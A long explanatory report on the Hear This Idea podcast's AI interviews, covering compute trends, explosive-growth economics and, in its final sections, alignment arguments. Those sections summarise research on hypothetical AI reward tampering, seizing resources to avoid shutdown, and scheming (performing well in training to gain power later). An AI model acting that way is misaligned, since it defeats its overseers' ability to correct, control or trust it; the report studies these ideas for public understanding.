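# Hear This Idea: the podcast's interviews on AI risk, alignment and takeoff

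## The podcast and its interviews on AI

*Hear This Idea* is an interview podcast about philosophy, the social sciences and effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to try to find the ways of doing the most good. Fin Moorhouse and Luca Righetti have hosted it since January 2020. Of the 84 numbered episodes released by the end of 2025, twelve deal mainly with advanced AI or with dangers it might worsen, and half of those came out in a single run between March and July 2023. The twelve last a little over 24 hours in total. Their guests discuss how soon AI might transform the economy, whether a very capable system would do what its developers meant it to do, how much it would help people who want to cause harm, and what governments and companies should do in response.

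### The hosts and the show

The podcast began at the University of Cambridge, where Fin Moorhouse studied philosophy and Luca Righetti studied economics, according to their profile page at the Cambridge Journal of Law, Politics and Art. In the podcast's launch notes, they introduced themselves as two undergraduates who thought academics' work deserved a hearing outside the lecture hall. They drew their guests mainly from philosophy and the social sciences because they studied those subjects. On 25 January 2020 they released their first four interviews, on the Industrial Revolution, right-wing populism and Christianity, rational choice theory, and the economics of gym membership. The podcast's entry on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, dates the launch to December 2019 and cites an introductory post of 2 December. The hosts probably posted the introduction some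 weeks before the first interviews.

Better-known guests followed, including the philosopher Peter Singer and the economist Bryan Caplan, and the hosts increasingly covered large-scale dangers such as engineered pathogens, nuclear war and the failure of the world's food supply. But before February 2023, only one numbered episode was mainly about AI, a May 2021 interview with the economist Phil Trammell.

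By then both hosts had worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre that studied threats to humanity's survival. The Hear This Idea home page was out of date in June 2026. It still listed Righetti at Open Philanthropy, a large grant-making organisation, and Moorhouse at Longview Philanthropy, whose grant programmes include one on nuclear weapons. Righetti is now a senior research fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), where he leads a team that investigates national security risks from advanced AI, according to GovAI's *Luca Righetti*. He also collaborates with METR, which evaluates AI systems, and holds a role at the Forecasting Research Institute, according to MATS's *Luca Righetti*, a mentor's page for a research training programme. Moorhouse is a researcher at Forethought, which studies how to manage the transition to advanced AI. Forethought's *Fin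 Moorhouse* lists several papers he wrote with the philosopher William MacAskill, including *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*.

Both hosts have gone from interviewing people about AI risk to working on it, though in different areas. Righetti's publications at GovAI are about bioterrorism, bomb plots and the cost of cybercrime, which are close to the subjects of the show's interviews on biological and cyber weapons. Moorhouse's publications are about what happens if AI progress becomes very fast. Neither host is a neutral broadcaster on AI, though they call the podcast an entirely personal project, unconnected with their employers.

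New episodes have become rare. After an interview on cyberweapons in March 2025, the hosts released nothing until 1 November 2025, when they published episode 84, a conversation with the economist Dean Spears about population decline. In its notes they announced that they were back from a hiatus and would publish less often. The feed contained nothing newer in April 2026. It is a little unclear whether the show is over. In *Will there be an intelligence explosion?*, an undated podcast interview with Moorhouse, Toby introduced him as a former co-host. But the Berkman Klein Center's *Fin Moorhouse*, a speaker page for a Harvard event in April 2026, describes him as still hosting it, and Moorhouse's own forum profile also uses the present tense.

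### How the hosts framed the 2023 series

The hosts planned their AI episodes as a series, which they had seldom done with other subjects. They opened it on 24 February 2023 with a reading of *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe* that lasted two hours and forty minutes. Benjamin Hilton had written the article for 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on careers with a large social benefit. Moorhouse and Righetti explained that they wanted listeners to have an introduction to the problem first, and doubted that they could write a better one.

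That choice meant that people who listened in order first heard a long case that AI might threaten humanity's survival, from an organisation that recommends the problem to people choosing a career, and only then heard researchers scrutinise it. The hosts said openly that the article explained why someone might prioritise the problem, and several later interviews ended with advice on how to join the field.

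On 2 March, the podcast followed with a short interview with the historian Chris Miller about the semiconductor industry, as a primer on how AI had got to where it was. In the notes to episode 60, on 15 March, the hosts divided the argument into the claim that AI is likely to become transformatively powerful within our lifetimes and the claim that such AI could cause a catastrophe unless people introduce it very carefully.

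Four terms carry most of the weight here, and in the interviews generally.

- *Transformative AI* is AI that changes the economy and society about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The definition turns on effects. A system need not be conscious or resemble a human mind to qualify, and a large number of narrower systems might do it between them.
- *Existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential. The second half matters, since it takes in futures where people survive under arrangements that they can never escape or improve.
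- *Alignment* is the task of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend. An aligned system can still do great damage if the developers, or whoever controls it, intend something bad.
- *Takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far beyond it. The debate is over how fast this would happen: a takeoff lasting decades would leave time to notice mistakes and pass laws, and one lasting weeks would leave almost none.

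The conclusion depends on both claims. The probability that transformative AI causes a catastrophe within a given period is the probability that such AI arrives in that period, multiplied by the probability of catastrophe given that it has arrived. With invented figures of 80 per cent for arrival and 10 per cent for catastrophe given arrival, the overall probability is 8 per cent. A listener can therefore reject the conclusion by rejecting either claim, and evidence for one does not support the other. For instance, fast growth in the computing power behind AI is evidence about whether transformative AI is coming, but not about whether it will be dangerous.

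The first claim is weaker than it may sound. People who were undergraduates in 2020 can expect to live into the 2070s or beyond, so "within our lifetimes" allows half a century for AI to become transformative. Someone who thought in 2023 that transformative AI was forty years away could easily have accepted the claim.

The second claim is looser and covers several kinds of catastrophe. One might come from a system that pursues goals nobody intended, from people who use a perfectly obedient system to build weapons, or from competition that pushes everyone toward an outcome nobody would have chosen. The phrase about being careful leaves open how hard the necessary care would be and whether the companies and governments involved would take it. Most of the series falls within this second claim.

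The two-part argument also leaves out a kind of danger. AI that fell well short of transforming the economy could still help someone make a pathogen or break into a power grid, and a person could worry about that while rejecting the first claim. The show's two interviews on weapons, which came later, in December 2023 and March 2025, deal with this possibility. The hosts did not present them as steps in the argument.

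### The interviews

The format goes back to the launch notes. Guests explain their field and their research, and when the subject is technical, the hosts first ask them to walk through it. This suits listeners new to a subject, but it makes it harder for the hosts to challenge the explanations they asked for. The hosts evidently thought about this problem. In July 2022 they marked their fiftieth episode with a conversation between themselves, whose listed topics included past mistakes, what they had learned about asking better questions, and "Should we argue with guests more?", which suggests they had mostly not been arguing.

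Open disagreement was unusual on the show. One exception came in March 2021, when the hosts made a joint episode with Ben Chugg and Vaden Masrani of the podcast *Increments* to find out where they differed over longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a top moral priority. The hosts warned listeners that it was less serious and less polished than their interviews.

In the AI episodes, Moorhouse and Righetti seem to have taken a middle course by putting objections as questions, often ones that other people had already published. Michael Cohen predicts in a paper that advanced agents will interfere with the source of their reward. They raised the objection that a trained system may not aim at reward, and linked to two essays on the point. They asked Tamay Besiroglu why academic economists take so little interest in explosive growth if it is as plausible as he thinks. These topics,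 and the posts and dates below, come from their episode notes.

| No. | Date | Guest | Post at the time | Question discussed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 17 May 2021 | Phil Trammell | Research associate, Global Priorities Institute, Oxford | By what routes could AI change economic growth? |
| 60 | 15 March 2023 | Jaime Sevilla | Director, Epoch | How fast are the computing power and algorithms behind AI improving, and will data run short? |
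| 63 | 13 May 2023 | Ben Garfinkel | Research fellow, Oxford; acting director, GovAI | How have the arguments for AI risk held up, and what should governance researchers study? |
| 64 | 7 June 2023 | Michael Aird | Senior research manager, Rethink Priorities | What can people do to reduce existential risk from AI? |
| 65 | 10 June 2023 | Katja Grace | Head of AI Impacts | Does the case for existential risk hold up, and should AI development slow down? |
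| 66 | 25 June 2023 | Michael Cohen | Doctoral student, Oxford | Would an advanced AI trained by reward tamper with the signal that rewards it? |
| 67 | 18 July 2023 | Guive Assadi | Research scholar, GovAI | Will humanity choose its future, or will competition settle it? |
| 74 | 19 December 2023 | Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley | Associate professor, George Mason University | How hard is it to make biological weapons, and could AI make it easier? |
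| 76 | 16 March 2024 | Joe Carlsmith | Senior research analyst, Open Philanthropy | Might an AI perform well in training in order to gain power later? |
| 77 | 25 July 2024 | Elizabeth Seger | Director of technology policy, Demos | When do the costs of letting anyone download a powerful model outweigh the benefits? |
| 79 | 14 September 2024 | Tamay Besiroglu | Associate director, Epoch AI | Could AI make the economy grow many times faster than today? |
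| 83 | 13 March 2025 | Max Smeets | Senior researcher, ETH Zurich | Why are cyber operations difficult, and what would AI need to be able to do to change that? |

The guests come from a small circle. Epoch, which studies trends in AI, and GovAI each supplied two of the twelve. Carlsmith worked at Open Philanthropy, as Righetti did for a time, and the hosts mentioned when introducing Aird that they knew him from the Future of Humanity Institute. None of the twelve held a post at a company that builds leading AI models. Most of the guests, including those who express doubts, already thought the risk worth studying. Grace, for example, runs a research project on the future of AI and wrote one of the fuller lists of objections to the standard case for existential risk. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Smeets are further from this circle. Both came to AI from the study of weapons programmes, and their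 interviews concern the obstacles people face when they try to build or use such weapons.

AI also comes up in interviews with the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield on regulation (37), the researcher Damon Binder on economic history and physics (a January 2023 bonus episode), Miller on semiconductors (59), the futurist Anders Sandberg on humanity's long-term prospects (62), the video essayist Jon Y on chip manufacturing (69) and the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel on digital consciousness (75). By 2024 the hosts were raising it in conversations on quite different subjects. For example, they asked Jacob Trefethen, who oversees science funding at Open Philanthropy, whether AI would soon do all the research on global health anyway.

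The podcast gives takeoff speed less attention than its place in the wider debate would suggest. The two-claim framing leaves it out, and no numbered episode has it as its main subject, although Trammell's and Besiroglu's interviews on economic growth come close. Tom Davidson, known for a model that estimates takeoff speed from the computing power available to AI developers, has no episode in the feed. He explained the model in 2023 on the 80,000 Hours and Future of Life Institute podcasts.

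Davidson has since become Moorhouse's colleague at Forethought. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), the interviewer Daniel Filan introduced him as a senior research fellow there who works on takeoff speeds and, more recently, on the threat of people using AI to seize power. Moorhouse is the main host of Forethought's own podcast, *ForeCast*, according to Forethought's *Re-introducing ForeCast*. Davidson has been a guest on it at least twice. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, which My Podcast Data dates to 26 March 2025, is about whether AI that automates AI research could set off rapidly accelerating progress through better software. Forethought's *How can we prevent AI-enabled coups* covers practical safeguards against people using AI to seize power. The notes to these two episodes don't name the interviewer, but it was probably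 Moorhouse.

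## Growth in computing power and the prospect of explosive economic growth

Three of the interviews bear on the claim that AI is likely to become transformative within our lifetimes. Jaime Sevilla discussed what goes into AI systems, while Phil Trammell and Tamay Besiroglu discussed what such systems might do to the economy. Yearly quadrupling of the computing power behind AI is not enough to show that an economic revolution is coming. That conclusion requires a separate argument, which is much less secure than the measurements of computing power.

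### What goes into AI progress

In the episode *Jaime Sevilla on Trends in Machine Learning*, Sevilla named three sources of progress: training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model), data, and algorithmic efficiency (how little compute a developer needs to reach a given performance). He gave compute and algorithms about equal credit for past progress. He said data had mattered less because developers had always had more than they could use.

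Until about 2010, training compute doubled about every 20 months. The number of transistors on a chip was doubling at roughly the same rate, as Moore's law describes, so researchers were probably getting better machines for the same money. Then they began to spend more as well, and the doubling time fell to six months. Sevilla took these figures from *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning*, which he wrote with colleagues. They estimated each model's compute either from the hardware and the length of the training run or by counting the operations in the model's design, and for some models they did both as a check. In 2018, Amodei and Hernandez had estimated a doubling time of 3.4 months, but they had only about 15 data points.

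Algorithmic efficiency is harder to measure, because modern designs show their full advantage only at large scale. A small test comparing how much compute an old design and a new one need to reach the same result therefore understates the progress. Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, Sevilla's colleagues at Epoch, corrected for this by working out how much compute the old design would need to match a modern one. For image recognition, they found that the compute needed for a given result halved every nine months.

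A doubling every six months is a factor of 4 a year, and a halving every nine months is a factor of 2^(12/9), or about 2.5. Multiplying the two gives about 10, so if we count better algorithms as extra hardware, the leading developers' computing power was growing about tenfold a year, or a thousandfold in three years. This assumes that the figure for image recognition holds in other areas, where Sevilla thought progress might be even faster.

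Sevilla explained that exponential growth in the inputs to AI systems has produced roughly linear improvement on the usual technical measures. He expected growth in compute to slow eventually, since sustaining it would at some point take more than the whole economy. Epoch's simple extrapolation had compute growing about 100,000-fold in ten years, whereas doubling every six months without slowing would multiply it by a million.

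Sevilla thought developers would probably use up the best text, such as books and Wikipedia, before 2030. Lower-quality text, such as social media posts and transcribed videos, might last into the 2030s. He did not expect this to end progress. Developers had never needed to use data sparingly, and he listed several things they might try once they did, including training models on text written by other models and discarding the least useful examples. He also noted that a child hears about 140 million words before adulthood, while the top models of early 2023 trained on about a trillion, roughly 7,000 times as many. Moorhouse objected that children learn from much besides words, and Sevilla agreed. The comparison shows that it is possible to learn more from less data, but it is weak evidence that anyone will soon work out how.

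Sevilla gave a median estimate of around 2043 for transformative AI, and said that estimates within Epoch ranged from twelve to a hundred years away. He guessed that AI would take between five and ten years to go from doing 20 per cent of the economic tasks that people can do remotely to doing all of them. This is one of the podcast's few direct answers on takeoff speed.

### Trammell on machines as workers and as researchers

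Two years earlier, in Hear This Idea's *Phil Trammell on Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2021), the hosts discussed a working paper by Trammell and the economist Anton Korinek that surveys how AI might change growth. Trammell counted an effect as transformative if growth became noticeably faster than today's 2 or 3 per cent a year, say 8 per cent, or if the growth rate kept rising without limit.

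Trammell started with the case where AI doesn't cause explosive growth. Economists think of production as combining labour with capital, meaning machines, buildings and desks. Capital can accumulate but labour can't, so output eventually stops growing unless people find ways for each worker to do more, as washing machines did for laundry. If AI is another invention of this sort, even a very good one, Trammell saw no reason to expect more from it than from earlier inventions.

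If machines can replace workers in production, capital can supply the labour too, and growth no longer has a ceiling. Trammell guessed that growth might reach about 20 per cent a year, though he asked not to be quoted on the exact number.

The effect on wages depends on how easily machines can replace workers. The hosts' write-up uses the formula Y = A(αK^γ + βL^γ)^(1/γ), where Y is output, A is technology, K is capital, L is labour, α and β are weights, and γ measures how easily capital can replace labour. If A and L are both 1, and α, β and γ are all ½, machines are a decent but imperfect substitute for people. With one unit of capital, output is 1 and the wage is 0.5. With a hundred units, output is about 30 and the wage is 2.75. Workers earn more than five times as much as before because each has many more machines to work with, but their share of total income falls from half to about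 9 per cent.

If machines can do everything a person does, this protection disappears. Nobody would pay a worker more than it costs to rent the equivalent robot, and Trammell expected that cost to keep falling. He also described the economist Robin Hanson's idea that this change could happen without a technical breakthrough. Suppose someone already knows how to build a perfect robot, but it costs a billion dollars. Ordinary growth raises wages until the robot is worth buying, and then wages fall. In every scenario with transformative growth, labour's share of income drops towards zero. Trammell thought this need not mean extreme inequality if most people own some of the capital or the government redistributes its returns.

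The other route is for machines to do research, which Trammell thought could change growth even more. In the write-up's basic model, better technology raises both wages and the returns to capital, so workers would gain from this research as long as production still needed them. If machines took over production too, wages would again depend on how fully they replaced people.

But Trammell doubted that AI would improve itself in an accelerating spiral, remarking that brain surgeons could also, in principle, operate on each other until they were infinitely clever. An AI that becomes twice as clever will speed up its own progress only if the next improvement is less than twice as hard to find. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, a 2020 paper by Bloom and colleagues, suggests that this condition fails in almost every field they examined. Doubling the density of computer chips, for example, takes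 more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Trammell thought economists were wrong to dismiss a growth explosion, but that one would most likely not happen within a hundred years.

### Besiroglu's case for explosive growth

Besiroglu came to a very different conclusion in the Hear This Idea episode *Tamay Besiroglu on Explosive Growth from AI*, released in September 2024. He defined explosive growth as around 30 per cent a year, about ten times faster than rich countries have experienced.

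His argument begins with the fact that any number of people can use the same idea, such as an equation, whereas a hundred people who need computers need a hundred computers. If an economy doubles all its workers and capital, copying every factory and office should roughly double output. There are also twice as many researchers, some of whom will find better ways of doing things, so output more than doubles. Economists call this increasing returns to scale.

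Increasing returns produce accelerating growth only if people can turn the extra output into more of every input. For most of history they did, because more food meant more people, who had more ideas. In rich countries this stopped when families no longer responded to higher incomes by having more children, and growth settled at a steady rate. AI that could replace human workers would restart the process. A company could spend its profits on computers, run more AI workers on them, and spend the proceeds on more computers. Besiroglu stressed that the AI need not be cleverer or faster than a person, since a machine that duplicated human beings would have the same effect.

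AI may have a further source of increasing returns. Epoch AI points out in an article that a developer can train a model once and then run as many copies as it has hardware for. Training a leading model may take tens of thousands of chips, while running each copy takes only a few dozen.

A simple equation shows why returns to scale matter so much. Suppose an economy of size X grows according to dX/dt = sX^(1+e), with s = 0.05 and X starting at 1. Here e reflects how much more than double output becomes when inputs double. The table gives the number of years each 16-fold increase in X takes.

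| Growth in X | e = 0.25 (increasing returns) | e = 0 (constant returns) | e = −0.25 (decreasing returns) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 16 | 40 | 55 | 80 |
| 16 to 256 | 20 | 55 | 160 |
| 256 to 4,096 | 10 | 55 | 320 |

All three economies start out growing at 5 per cent a year. With e at 0.25, the growth rate doubles to 10 per cent by year 40 and reaches 40 per cent by year 70. In year 80 the equation gives infinite output. This is an illustration, not a forecast. It leaves out the time that research takes, and some physical limit would have to intervene before year 80. Besiroglu made the same point about his own models, which don't specify where the acceleration ends.

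Besiroglu relied on the same paper as Trammell but drew nearly the opposite lesson from it. The paper puts the return on research at about 0.3. Other studies put the return on labour and capital close to 1, and any total above 1 gives increasing returns. Whether e is above zero therefore seems to depend on whether copying everything in the economy comes close to doubling output. If it does, a few new ideas are enough to push the total above 1, and the growing difficulty of research only delays the acceleration. But if some scarce input held the return on copying down to 0.6, adding 0.3 for research would bring the total to only 0.9.

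The evidence here is thin, as Besiroglu acknowledged. He estimated that figures for the return on research across the whole economy rest on the equivalent of about three data points, and said that much of the data on long-run growth comes from population estimates from the 1970s. He also said that the theory correctly predicts today's growth, since output in rich countries grows by about 3 per cent a year, which is "on the order of" their population growth. This overstates the match, because the populations of rich countries mostly grow by less than 1 per cent a year.

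He had better data on software. He and his colleagues studied the chess program Stockfish, whose developers test each proposed improvement in games against the existing version. Doubling the growth in research effort slightly less than doubled the rate of improvement. On its own, this suggests diminishing returns, but the measurement holds computing power fixed, and computing power would also increase in a growing economy.

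### The objections

Moorhouse took several of his objections from *Explosive growth from AI automation*, a review that his guest, Besiroglu, had written with Erdil, so Besiroglu was often answering points he had already considered.

Besiroglu thought explosive growth could happen without AI doing research. If AI did every other job, people could still build up a workforce of machines far faster than they can raise children. He and Erdil calculated that the AI equivalent of one worker could cost around $100,000 a year to run and still allow explosive growth, provided that people invested enough of their income in adding more AI workers. This figure excludes the cost of training, which he expected to be enormous but spread over a great many copies.

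He argued that growth could still be explosive even if some jobs always stay with humans, perhaps because people insist on human teachers or judges. Automating 80 or 90 per cent of tasks might raise output a hundredfold or a thousandfold, and if that happened within two or three decades, growth would be explosive while it lasted. A thousandfold increase in 20 years is about 41 per cent a year, which meets his definition of explosive growth, but a hundredfold increase in 30 years is about 17 per cent a year, which falls well short. He also conceded that automating only the jobs people can do remotely, around 30 per cent of the US economy on the estimates he had seen, would probably not be enough.

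Besiroglu expected regulation to delay explosive growth by several years at most. His historical example was Britain, which from the late 1700s banned the export of industrial machinery and forbade skilled craftsmen to work abroad, but still failed to keep the Industrial Revolution to itself. Moorhouse noted that Britain's motive was protectionist. The example is therefore weak evidence about whether a government could restrain a technology it feared.

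Moorhouse then brought up nuclear power, which the world has largely declined to build despite the apparent benefits. Besiroglu replied that much less was at stake with nuclear power than with AI. Energy accounts for about 5 per cent of what the world spends on inputs, while labour accounts for 65 to 70 per cent, and people don't use much more energy when it gets cheaper. Governments would therefore find AI harder to give up, though they might still do so. Besiroglu thought that if AI never became very powerful, the most likely reason would be an early ban on large training runs. He expected such a ban to become harder to enforce, because the compute needed for a given capability was halving about every eight months.

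On physical limits, he pointed out that people build on about 1 per cent of the usable land and that the sun supplies roughly a thousand times the energy they consume. These limits are distant at today's growth rates, but if energy use rose in step with output at 30 per cent a year, it would reach a thousand times today's level in about 26 years. Greater efficiency would postpone that date, so energy seems more likely to end explosive growth than to prevent it. Besiroglu took the general risk of a bottleneck more seriously than any particular shortage. Growth has accelerated before and then stalled when people ran short of something they couldn't make more of, most recently labour, and the same could happen with an input that nobody has thought of. The episode's notes also list running out of data, but the published transcript doesn't include that discussion, so this report relies on Sevilla's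 answer.

Few economists study explosive growth, even if it follows from ordinary growth models. Besiroglu said that the field was "dropping the ball" and that his colleagues wouldn't accept the premise of AI that can replace most workers. They had grown used to explaining, usually correctly, why the latest invention would not transform the economy. In Epoch AI's *Epoch After Hours*, he recalled that when he told a development economist growth might reach 30 per cent a year, the economist asked whether he meant per decade. Trammell had made a similar complaint in 2021, citing a survey on long-run growth in which respondents were asked when the rate would fall below 1 per cent but had no way to say that it might rise.

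This describes the profession fairly, but it doesn't show that the profession is wrong. The economist Matt Clancy, for one, debated the question at length with Besiroglu in *The Great Inflection*, a written exchange for the magazine *Asterisk*. Interest has also grown. Trammell moved to Stanford, where he helped organise a 2025 course on the economics of transformative AI, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab. By June 2026 Google DeepMind had a director of "AGI economics", Alex Imas of the University of Chicago. He and Trammell discussed on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast whether capital would take a larger share of income.

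Besiroglu ended by putting the chance of explosive growth this century at close to 80 per cent. He had just said that it was about three in four if AI could replace most workers. There would be little reason to expect explosive growth without such AI, so the overall chance can hardly be higher than that, and both figures are probably best read as "about three in four". He and Erdil had been more guarded in the review, where they called explosive growth plausible but high confidence unwarranted. In 2025 they founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, so Besiroglu now has a commercial interest in the outcome he was predicting. They still did not expect AGI soon. When Dwarkesh Patel interviewed them that year, he titled the opening chapter "AGI will take another 3 decades".

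### Faster AI and faster growth in 2026

Sevilla expected steady gains from AI for at least a decade, but so far they have come faster than expected. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several possible trends to four measures of AI capability and found strong evidence of acceleration in three. It attributes the acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI reports that the best score on its own capabilities index rose almost twice as fast over two years as in the previous two, speeding up around April 2024.

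No large economy is growing at anything like 30 per cent a year, the rate of explosive growth that Besiroglu had in mind. On Epoch AI's podcast, Sevilla and his colleague Yafah Edelman discussed a forecast of 10 per cent a year, which they expected economists to call insane. They also thought that people were taking up AI extraordinarily quickly, which would shorten the delay between a new capability and its economic effects. But the delay still makes slow growth in 2026 hard to interpret, because one would expect it if Besiroglu is wrong, and also if he is right but AI can't yet replace most workers.

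Early signs would probably appear in AI research, where the feedback would start. METR (2026) cites two estimates, based on researchers' self-reports, that AI multiplies their productivity by about two and about four. Both estimates come with strong caveats in the original reports. Even if they are right, a researcher who works twice as fast may not make discoveries twice as fast, because some experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. Trammell has been studying how much this holds research back, though neither he nor Besiroglu raised the problem on the podcast. The economist Basil Halperin, interviewed about explosive growth on Justified Posteriors, also thinks that much depends on how far research can be automated, how quickly ideas run out and how much progress in one industry helps others.

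Real GDP is also a problematic measure of explosive growth. Trammell said in an October 2025 conversation with Epoch's Anson Ho that "real GDP is not a quantity", and he had explained part of the difficulty to Hear This Idea four years earlier. Economists compare output across years by asking how much of the old goods people would give up for the new ones. This works over short periods, but Trammell would not trade his plumbing for any amount of ancient Roman cotton, and it would be absurd to conclude that he is infinitely richer than a Roman. If AI mostly produces things that nobody could buy before, the official growth rate may be a poor guide to how much has changed.

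## Whether advanced AI would pursue goals its developers did not intend

AI could transform the economy while doing exactly what its developers wanted, so the hosts' second claim, that it could cause a catastrophe, needs a separate argument. Three guests discussed whether advanced systems would pursue goals their developers did not intend. Katja Grace looked for weaknesses in the general argument that they would, while Michael Cohen and Joe Carlsmith each examined one way it could happen.

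### Grace's doubts about the basic case

In Hear This Idea's *Katja Grace on Slowing Down AI*, Grace reduced the case for AI risk to three premises: very capable AI systems will have goals, meaning they will try to bring about particular things in the world; those goals will probably be bad for people; and very clever systems with bad goals will be able to overpower humanity. She found all three plausible but none secure.

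The main reason to expect advanced AI to have goals is that goals are useful, since telling a system what you want is easier than doing the job yourself with a set of tools. Grace thought this argument was weaker than it seems. A system that books an appointment by checking your calendar and phoning someone is goal-directed enough to be worth paying for, but it isn't maximising anything, and the arguments for catastrophe are mostly about maximisers. Companies likewise want most of their employees to know their role and stick to it rather than be single-minded.

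Moorhouse objected that systems with long-term goals should eventually win out because they try to stick around. Grace agreed that this pressure exists but doubted that it would be the strongest. By the same reasoning, we should mostly see animals with long-term plans, yet there are a great many cows because people like to eat them. But this example only works while people do the selecting, and whether they will keep that power is part of the dispute.

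Grace was most hopeful about the second premise. One traditional worry is that human values are so intricate that a small mistake in describing them would be disastrous. If you wrote down everything people value but forgot boredom, you might get one pleasant experience repeated for ever. Grace thought AI was unlikely to make such an obvious omission, because it can learn from examples. Most people would struggle to describe a human face in words, but systems that learn from many examples draw faces that people can hardly tell from photographs.

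Moorhouse added that ChatGPT usually understood what he meant even when he worded it imprecisely. Righetti was less reassured, because asking an image classifier for the most doglike picture possible often produces something hallucinatory. He thought a system that seems sensible in ordinary use might likewise not stay sensible when it pursues a goal to the extreme. Grace replied that people would just use the sensible version, but accepted that this wouldn't help if the system escaped their control.

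Moorhouse then pointed out that a system could understand what people want and not care. It might even behave well in training to keep some other goal. Grace said she didn't know this argument well enough to judge it, but noted that training changes a model whether it does well or badly, so behaving well wouldn't keep it intact. The model would have to know which changes it preferred, which would require understanding its own workings. It is also unclear what would preserve its real goals if they no longer affected its behaviour.

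On the third premise, Grace suggested asking how much thinking goes towards each set of goals, not just how clever the most capable system is. A misaligned AI that has to do useful work so that people keep running it can't spend all its effort on taking over, and people would have their own AI tools. She also compared AI with corporations, which can do many things no individual can and have goals that differ somewhat from humanity's, but haven't destroyed the world. One possible reply to this comparison, she said, is that corporations are destroying the world slowly and AI would speed them up. Another is that corporations are made of people, who can refuse to go along, while a company staffed by AI might lack that check.

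None of these objections convinced Grace that the risk was small. She had once put the chance of the world being destroyed at about 19 per cent, and thought her estimate might now be higher. If each premise were equally likely given the ones before it, each would need a probability of only about 57 per cent to produce the 19 per cent figure. Someone can therefore seriously doubt every step and still think the danger is large, which is why she went on to discuss slowing AI down.

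### Cohen on agents that tamper with their reward

Cohen's argument applies even when the developers have specified exactly the right goal. It concerns reinforcement learning, in which a program takes actions, observes the results and receives a numerical reward. The program learns how its actions affect future rewards and picks the actions it predicts will bring the most reward.

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) argues that a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind would try to seize control of the reward, which Cohen calls input tampering. He explained the idea in the Hear This Idea episode *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, using an imaginary box that always correctly displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. The developers point a camera at the box, and a program reads the number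 and passes it to the agent as a reward.

The agent's reward might be the number on the box or the number the camera records, and both explanations fit everything the agent has seen. To test them, the agent can put a piece of paper between the box and the camera. Suppose the box shows 0.6 and the agent writes a 1 on the paper. If the reward came from the box, the agent would get 0.6. It gets 1, so it concludes that the reward depends on the number the camera records, and it no longer has any reason to improve the world.

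The agent would then want the camera to see a 1 for ever. In The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, Cohen and Hutter point out that more energy would always help it protect the camera from asteroids, cosmic rays or human interference. People need that energy too, to grow food, for example. Moorhouse asked why the agent wouldn't alter its own memory to register the maximum reward, which seems much easier than taking over the world. Cohen replied that people would notice and shut it down, so it would still have to take over the world.

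The conclusion depends on six assumptions:

1. The agent is at least as good as a person at forming hypotheses about where its reward comes from.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, and so sees the value of testing those hypotheses.
3. It doesn't start out thinking that the box is a vastly more plausible source of reward than the camera.
4. Testing costs little compared with what the agent could gain.
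5. The agent has some way of taking over the world.
6. It can beat less capable opponents, such as people, in any contest that it is possible to win.

The argument would not apply to some agents. A chess program would probably never consider that a computer on Earth was scoring its games, because "I get rewarded for winning" is a far simpler explanation. An agent that cares only about the next hour's reward has little time to experiment, let alone to take control. Cohen has also designed a pessimistic agent, which judges each plan by the worst outcome it finds plausible and so avoids doing anything radically new. He also proposes sealing an agent in a room with its operator and having it care only about rewards it receives before the operator leaves. It might still manipulate the operator, which he thought would be bad but not a disaster. But long-term planning in the open world is also what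 would make an agent most useful.

Righetti suggested covering the camera a few times during training and telling the agent that those rewards didn't count. Cohen answered that the agent could amend its theory. If the developers pressed a button to cancel a reward, the agent could conclude that reward is whatever the camera sees when nobody is pressing the button.

Moorhouse also wondered whether somewhat weaker agents would cause smaller versions of the problem. Cohen doubted it, because an agent too weak to take over would foresee that people would switch it off if it misbehaved. His prediction is therefore hard to test, since seeing a weaker agent leave its reward alone would teach us little about what a stronger one would do.

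The main objection in the episode was that trained systems may not aim at reward at all. Moorhouse took it from two online essays, one by the researcher Alex Turner, and explained it with dogs. If a breeder picks the best performer from each litter and breeds from it, the dogs get better at the task without needing to know that anyone is selecting them, whereas a dog trained with treats may come to want more treats. Similarly, evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, but most of us don't try to have as many as possible.

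Cohen replied that an agent that must master one unfamiliar video game after another has to treat something it observes, such as the score, as evidence of what it should be doing. The agent can interfere with the score whether or not we call it a reward. He also thought a system was unlikely to collect far more reward than any person unless it was trying to. He said evolution was slow and could act only on lives that people actually lived, so it had no time to adapt us to sperm banks, whereas a training program can test an agent in imagined situations.

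These answers work best for agents that keep learning what their goal is during use. A system that learned its habits in training and never received another reward would have less to tamper with. Cohen predicted that such systems would be of limited use for some tasks.

### Carlsmith on scheming

A system might also seek reward as a means to something else. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, defines scheming as performing well in training in order to gain power later, either for the system itself or for other AIs. This is narrower than deception, which also includes lying about something unrelated to the AI's goals, or pretending to be better aligned than it is only to earn a higher reward today.

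Carlsmith distinguishes schemers from three other kinds of model that training might produce. Suppose developers reward a model for collecting gold coins. An episode is the period over which training pressures the model to care about the results of its actions.

| Carlsmith's term | What the model wants | Why it does well in training |
|---|---|---|
| Training saint | Gold coins | The developers reward it for collecting them |
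| Misgeneralised non-training-gamer | Anything made of gold | The only gold things in training were coins |
| Reward-on-the-episode seeker | Reward, within the episode | It works out what earns reward |
| Schemer | Something beyond the episode | It expects good performance to bring power later |

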